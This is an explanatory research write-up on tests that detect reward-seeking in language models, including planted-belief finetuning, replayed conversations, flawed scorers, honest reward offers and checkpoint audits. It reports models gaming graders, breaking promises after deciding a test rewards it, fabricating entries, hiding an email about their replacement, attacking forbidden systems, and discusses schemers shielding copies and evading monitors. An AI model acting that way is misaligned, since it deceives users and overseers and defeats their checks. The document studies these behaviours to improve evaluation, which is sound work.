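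The models still reasoned about which test they were in. In one transcript from the promise task, the late checkpoint recalled from the planted documents that the leadership demanded honesty, and considered that it should admit failure if the task was testing for that. It then reasoned that a grader running unit tests would fail an honest answer, concluded that this must be a different kind of evaluation, and broke its promise. In another transcript, it wrote that "the environment might purposely test what agent prioritizes" and decided that code style mattered more than the promise.

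Such reasoning can hide score-seeking if the model concludes that the real grader differs from the one in the documents. A score-seeker might believe that coding graders reward finished work but suspect that a safety evaluator is watching this particular task. It would then keep its promise in both conditions, just as the score-seeker in the geography quiz answered Canberra. If a share r of runs ends in the same answer under both beliefs for this reason, and the model would otherwise have a gap of g, the measured gap is

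(1 − r) × g

Suppose an early checkpoint has a gap of 40 points and sees through the test in 10% of runs, while a late one has a gap of 60 points and sees through it in 50%. If the gap disappears in those runs, the measured gaps would be 36 and 30 points, and the stronger score-seeker would look weaker. This error can't have produced the rise in the gap during o3's training, because seeing through the test more often would have reduced the late checkpoint's measured gap.

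Noticing a test could also widen the gap, because the model may start to think about its grader, remember what the documents said, and act on it. This is still score-seeking by the definition used here, but the result would apply only to situations that make the model think about grading. The late checkpoint metagamed more than the early one and mentioned the planted preferences more often. Part of the rise in the gap may therefore reflect how readily the late checkpoint thought about graders in test-like tasks, and its gap in ordinary use could be smaller.

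Neither kind of quotation mark looks more virtuous, so a model that suspects a safety test has no obvious way to look good, which makes the style results harder to game. But a preference for single quotes is harmless, and a model might defer to a grader on quotation marks while refusing to lie for it. The honesty results concern behaviour that matters, but a score-seeking model that suspects a test can easily look good by being honest.

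### Null results and planted beliefs

A gap near zero is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so a null result on a new model could mean that the model isn't a score-seeker or that the set-up is poor. For example, Kimi K2.5 caught almost no errors in the promise task, but its reasoning mentioned the relevant documents in only about 1% of answers, so the lack of any change is weak evidence about its motives. Testers can ask a model whether it knows the planted facts, but the researchers found that a model can pass this check and still not use the facts in a task. They expect this to be a greater problem in long, complicated tasks, which are also where score-seeking could do the most harm.

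A model might also realise that someone planted the belief. It could then treat the belief as part of a test, which would bring back the problem the method is meant to avoid. To look for this, the researchers had language models scan about 80,000 answers for signs of doubt, then reviewed the most suspicious ones by hand. They found no clear case among the o3 checkpoints or the model organisms. In one answer out of about 26,000, a reward hacker considered that the information about graders might be a "red herring", but it later went back to using the grader's preferred quotation marks.

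This is encouraging for the models they tested, but the scan could detect only doubts a model wrote down. It left out the ten added evaluations, and the researchers didn't measure how many expressions of doubt the scanning models missed. Højmark and colleagues are unsure that the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice the planted belief and suppress behaviour that would reveal its preferences. The documents are now public, so future models may also be trained on them and learn to recognise the method.

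The evidence for a rise in score-seeking comes from one training run of one model. Outside researchers can repeat the measurements on gpt-oss-120b, but they would need access to OpenAI's checkpoints to repeat those on o3. None of the four checkpoints had been through safety training, which changed o3's behaviour considerably on other tests, so the 87% and 9% figures don't describe the released model.

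Contrastive SDF also can't separate terminal from instrumental score-seeking, because either kind would follow the grader in both conditions and produce the same gap.

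## Other test designs that reduce the distortion

Contrastive SDF changes a model's beliefs before the test begins, whereas most other designs change only the test. A good design keeps the model believing that something is grading it, hides which behaviour the testers care about, and produces a result that motives other than valuing the score wouldn't produce, but few designs do all three.

### Replaying real conversations

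Testers can hide a test by building it from real conversations. OpenAI did this when it simulated GPT-6 Astra's work in Codex. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. The new model writes fresh replies to a random sample of messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model. Graders with fixed instructions label any misbehaviour, and the rates they find are used to predict the new model's rates after release. OpenAI then checks the predictions by running the same graders on real traffic after the release.

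In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work to find out whether replayed conversations look like tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

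While working, GPT-5.2 metagamed in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% and 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. On every measure of awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

Replayed conversations hide a test well but are poor at detecting score-seeking, because a request for a recipe or a cover letter seldom makes the model think about a grader. A score-seeker with no grader in mind may behave just like an intent-aligned model. It might still behave differently if it always allows for the possibility that it is in training, which Mallen at Redwood Research considers quite plausible.

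Replays can reveal reward hacking without showing why the model does it. In "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1, a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found this before the release. But the audit wouldn't have shown whether the model was thinking about a grader or repeating a habit from training.

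The method is more useful for predicting how often a model will misbehave. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But some errors were large. For GPT-5.4, replays predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Replays also miss rare events, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

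Outside testers don't have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether they could use public ones instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic.

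Replayed conversations also go out of date. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes a pilot of the method and warns that the estimates reflect one point in time, because both the traffic and its own systems change. If developers find a misbehaviour in a set of replays, train against it and then replay the same set, the new rate may understate how often the model misbehaves in other conversations. The model may also have learned to misbehave only where its developers haven't caught it before. Testers can reduce this risk by setting aside conversations that nobody has used to improve the model.

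### Making agentic tests more realistic

Replays are harder to build when a model uses tools, because its commands may depend on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 sessions of Codex use by OpenAI's staff. They gave the simulator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

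The researchers checked the simulation's realism with the side-by-side comparison that OpenAI later used for Astra. The judge model picked the simulation as the real session 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it. The judge was GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against it over eight rounds, so a different judge might identify the simulation more often.

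Researchers can also judge the realism of invented scenarios by comparing them with real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test transcripts with transcripts from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers either show the model a test transcript and a real one together and ask which is the evaluation, or load a single transcript into its context and ask about it at the end. The side-by-side comparison is probably the stricter check of realism, because the model can use small differences that it might not notice in one transcript. The single-transcript method is closer to what a model sees during a test.

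Ivanov claims that LURE, a set of alignment tests, is indistinguishable from production data. Any such claim applies only to the model that tried to tell the two apart, and a later model may succeed.

Testers can also write many scenarios and keep only those that the model doesn't recognise as tests. This can remove the scenarios most useful for detecting score-seeking, because an open conflict between the grader and the user is a clue that the scenario is a test. The remaining scenarios may be realistic but contain no such conflict, and then a score-seeker and an intent-aligned model would behave alike.

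### Flawed scorers and better ones held back

Many ordinary tasks have a scorer that a model can satisfy without doing what the user wants. Testers can use such a task, let the model see that it will be scored, and judge its work by a better standard. Redwood Research recommends that developers keep some of their best checks out of training for this purpose. For example, they might train a coding model on unit tests, have experienced engineers review a sample of its code, and keep the engineers' verdicts out of training. If 90% of the model's programs pass the unit tests but the engineers accept only 60% of those they review, the model may have learned to satisfy the tests instead of the user.

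The engineers' verdicts are useful only if developers don't use them in training. If developers reward the model for pleasing the engineers, a score-seeker will learn to do so, and the gap will close without any change in the model's motive. Even a real gap doesn't prove score-seeking, since the model may just lack the skill to write better code. Mallen adds that a schemer might also cheat, to keep training from changing it.

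*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* contains a broad set of tasks with flawed scorers. The researchers looked for reward hacking, which they call specification gaming, in eight settings and judged it by their own criteria. Two of the settings use the same coding task at different levels of difficulty. The last column of the table gives an explanation other than score-seeking for the behaviour in each task.

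| Task | Behaviour that counts as gaming | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link to a rating form more often for angry customers | Not wanting to annoy them further |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty | Assuming that every file needs an entry |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a different assistant | Wanting to avoid replacement |
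| Sales | Recording invalid sales to reach a quota | The prompt makes the quota the top priority |
| Coding | Satisfying a unit test that expects a wrong output | The prompt asks for code that passes all tests |
| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader favours | Trusting the grader over its own knowledge |
| Multiple choice with a rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action because it earns more | Reading the reward as an instruction |

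All the models gamed the scorer at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. These models are from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The models rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but the researchers could see only part of most models' reasoning.

Two of the results could have narrower explanations than a general interest in scores. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the gaming rate by an average of 301% on coding tasks but only 43% on the others. The training data included many coding problems, so the models may have learned habits specific to code.

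The other result comes from the data-entry task, where the scoring script gives no credit unless there is an entry for every file. When the researchers told the models to skip impossible items, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. If the script stayed the same, a model that skipped an item got no credit, so a model that was committed to getting a high score and had read the script should have kept inventing summaries. Many of the models may have invented summaries earlier only because they saw no acceptable alternative.

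The customer service and email tasks are better designed to detect motives because the researchers compare two versions of each. A model that often omits the rating link will omit it for friendly customers too, so subtracting one version's rate from the other's removes the effect of this habit. However, the researchers count a negative difference as zero, so chance alone can make a model appear to game its rating. With 100 conversations in each version and a model that omits the link half the time in both, this rule would give an average gaming rate of about 3%.

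OpenAI used a similar idea to test GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking challenges in which a model proves it has succeeded by capturing a hidden "flag". Difficult problems from the benchmark had been central to an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and placed a second flag in the systems around the test, which the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it captured the proper flag in 1.3% of cases.

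This test keeps the model focused on a score and includes a forbidden way to get one. But Sol sometimes reasoned about how the trap was built, and Astra often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI's training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to stay within the limits of its task, or it may have learned that taking an easy route around a hard problem tends to reduce its reward.

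### Four versions of the answer-key quiz

The geography quiz described earlier had one wrong answer key and one graded test. Testers could learn more from four versions, in which the key is right or wrong and the model's answer is graded or ungraded. They would show the model the same key file whether or not its answer was graded. In the ungraded versions, a log would show that scoring was off and that the key was left over from an earlier job. All four versions would make clear that the user wants true answers, and most entries in every key would be correct, so that a wrong one looks like an ordinary mistake.

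Let W be the share of answers that give the wrong capital, Sydney. The testers would calculate

I = (W with a wrong key, graded − W with a wrong key, ungraded) − (W with a right key, graded − W with a right key, ungraded)

The first bracket measures how much grading increases agreement with the wrong key. The second removes any general tendency to make more mistakes under grading. A clearly positive I would indicate score-seeking. The table gives invented values of W for five kinds of model.

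| Model | Wrong key, graded | Wrong key, ungraded | Right key, graded | Right key, ungraded | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-seeker | 80% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 70 |
| Trusts the key over its own memory | 60% | 60% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Makes more mistakes when graded | 12% | 2% | 12% | 2% | 0 |
| Thinks the user wants graded answers to match the key | 80% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 70 |
| Score-seeker that recognises the test | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 0 |

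Running only the version with a wrong key and a grader doesn't distinguish the first two models. The multiple-choice task with a revealed score is close to that version, which is one reason its results are hard to interpret. The fourth model has the same pattern as the score-seeker, so the quiz works only if the model believes the user's statement that they want the truth.

A score-seeker that recognises the test can still go undetected. Recognition is likely to be highest in the version with a wrong key and a grader, because only that version contains a conflict. Suppose the score-seeker recognises the test in 90% of runs of that version, and in those runs gives the wrong capital only 10% of the time. The value of I would fall from 70 to 7. With 100 answers per version, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so this result couldn't be distinguished from zero. A high value of I is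 therefore much better evidence for score-seeking than a low value is against it.

### Honest tests

An honest test does not hide its purpose. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own parameters and training process inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model can probably work out that taking the reward might keep it from being deployed. A pure reward-on-the-episode seeker should take it anyway, because nothing after the current episode matters to it, so recognising the test gives it no reason to behave better.

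A schemer or an influence-seeker would probably decline an offer to set its own reward to the maximum, because it could lose more from exposure than it would gain from one high reward. An intent-aligned model should also decline if it understands that its developers don't want it to accept. Accepting is therefore good evidence that a model seeks score for its own sake, but declining doesn't distinguish an intent-aligned model from a schemer. Developers also need to say clearly what they prefer, because otherwise a helpful model might take the offer as an invitation and accept.

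The model has to believe the offer, and it has good reason not to, because developers could interrupt it as soon as it does something they dislike and train it not to do that again. The late o3 checkpoint often decided that an announced human review was a bluff, so it might have dismissed an honest offer too.

Developers could make honest offers more believable by building a reputation for honesty. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* proposes a trusted section of the prompt in which developers never misdescribe the reward. They would have to keep this commitment after training too, because a model that learns from its work during deployment could find out that they had lied.

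Training a model on honest tests can destroy the belief the tests depend on. If developers penalise a model for taking the reward, then in the model's experience the offer was false, because accepting it led to a lower reward. The model could learn to stop wanting the reward, or just to stop trusting such offers. With invented numbers, suppose a score-seeker believes the offer in 30% of runs and takes the reward in 90% of those, so it reveals itself in 27% of runs. If training reduces this to 3%, the model may want the reward much less, or it may want it just as much but now believe the offer in only about 3% of runs.

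Developers sometimes have one copy of a model monitor another, and Mallen describes how a score-seeker and a schemer might also behave differently in this situation. A score-seeker that cares only about its own reward in the current episode should report its copy's misbehaviour, since staying silent risks losing that reward. A schemer might protect a copy that shares its long-term goal. But an intent-aligned model would also report the misbehaviour, so this test could help identify a schemer but not a score-seeker.

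### Auditing checkpoints before safety training

Developers can run any of these tests on checkpoints from before safety training, before anyone has rewarded the model for appearing aligned. Such a model has had less practice at hiding its motives. The clearest evidence of score-seeking in o3 comes from such checkpoints.

An audit at this stage also lets developers check whether a model already reasons about reward before it enters safety training. Schoen reports that o3 did so explicitly on tasks like those researchers would use to train it against scheming. If an audit finds this habit, developers have a reason to distrust later good results, since the model may only have worked out what the scorer rewards.

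The audit doesn't show whether safety training removed the habit or only hid it. Tests of o3's checkpoints couldn't determine this for the released model. Early checkpoints also have some evaluation awareness, since it rose during o3's capabilities training.

The method may also be harder to apply to newer models. It worked on o3 because OpenAI finished a long stretch of capabilities training before it began safety training. OpenAI says its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra covered every stage, from choosing pre-training data to grading in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way may have no checkpoint from before any safety training. Testers could still compare its checkpoints, but a fall in score-seeking between two of them could come from either capabilities training or safety training.

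### Why silence about testing is a bad target

In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, Schoen warns developers against adjusting a test or a model, even indirectly, to stop the model from saying that it is in a test. For example, developers might repeatedly edit scenarios in Petri, a tool for automated audits, until a model no longer mentions evaluation. This process selects for silence about evaluation even though the developers never train the model on its remarks.

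Suppose a model recognises one scenario as a test in 80% of runs and writes this down in a tenth of those, so 8% of its transcripts mention a test. It recognises a second scenario as a test in 20% of runs but writes this down in half of those, so 10% of its transcripts mention a test. Testers who choose the scenario with fewer mentions will choose the first, even though the model recognises it as a test four times as often.

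Testers should still make scenarios more realistic, for example by fixing an impossible date that a model points out. They then need to check the result with a measure they didn't use while editing, such as a comparison with transcripts of real work. OpenAI suggests treating tests with a lot of written metagaming much like tests the model saw in training. Testers would then trust the result less instead of editing away the evidence of the problem.

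Training the model to stop making the remarks is riskier because it changes every later test. OpenAI warns that training against the chain of thought or against probes may make a model better at avoiding detection. Developers would then need another trusted measure to tell whether the reasoning had stopped or only become harder to see. OpenAI is checking new detection methods against the metagaming that models still write down, which would no longer work if developers trained the remarks away.

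Mallen describes why developers might still train against visible signs of misalignment. If training keeps producing models that show these signs, a company racing its competitors has to release such a model, train harder against the signs, or fall behind. Training against the signs may seem the most responsible choice, even though it could leave a score-seeker that is harder to notice, or favour a schemer that never showed the signs.

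### How the designs compare

| Design | Does the model believe it is graded? | Is the purpose hidden? | Can the result separate score-seeking from other motives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations | Seldom | Usually | No |
| More realistic scenarios | Depends on the scenario | Better than in older tests | Only if the grader and the user want different things |
| Flawed scorer with a better one held back | Yes | Often, unless the prompt reveals the conflict | Partly; habit, confusion and obedience can look the same |
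| Four-version quiz | In the two graded versions | Yes, if the wrong entry looks accidental | Yes, if the model knows that the user wants the truth |
| Honest test | Yes, if it believes the offer | No, by design | Accepting points to a pure score-seeker; declining is ambiguous |
| Checkpoint audit | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | As well as the test allows, but only for that checkpoint |
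| Contrastive SDF | Usually | Better than when the prompt states the conflict | Mostly, but not terminal from instrumental score-seeking |
| Steering towards deployment | Possibly not, because steering may weaken this belief too | Possibly | Not by itself |
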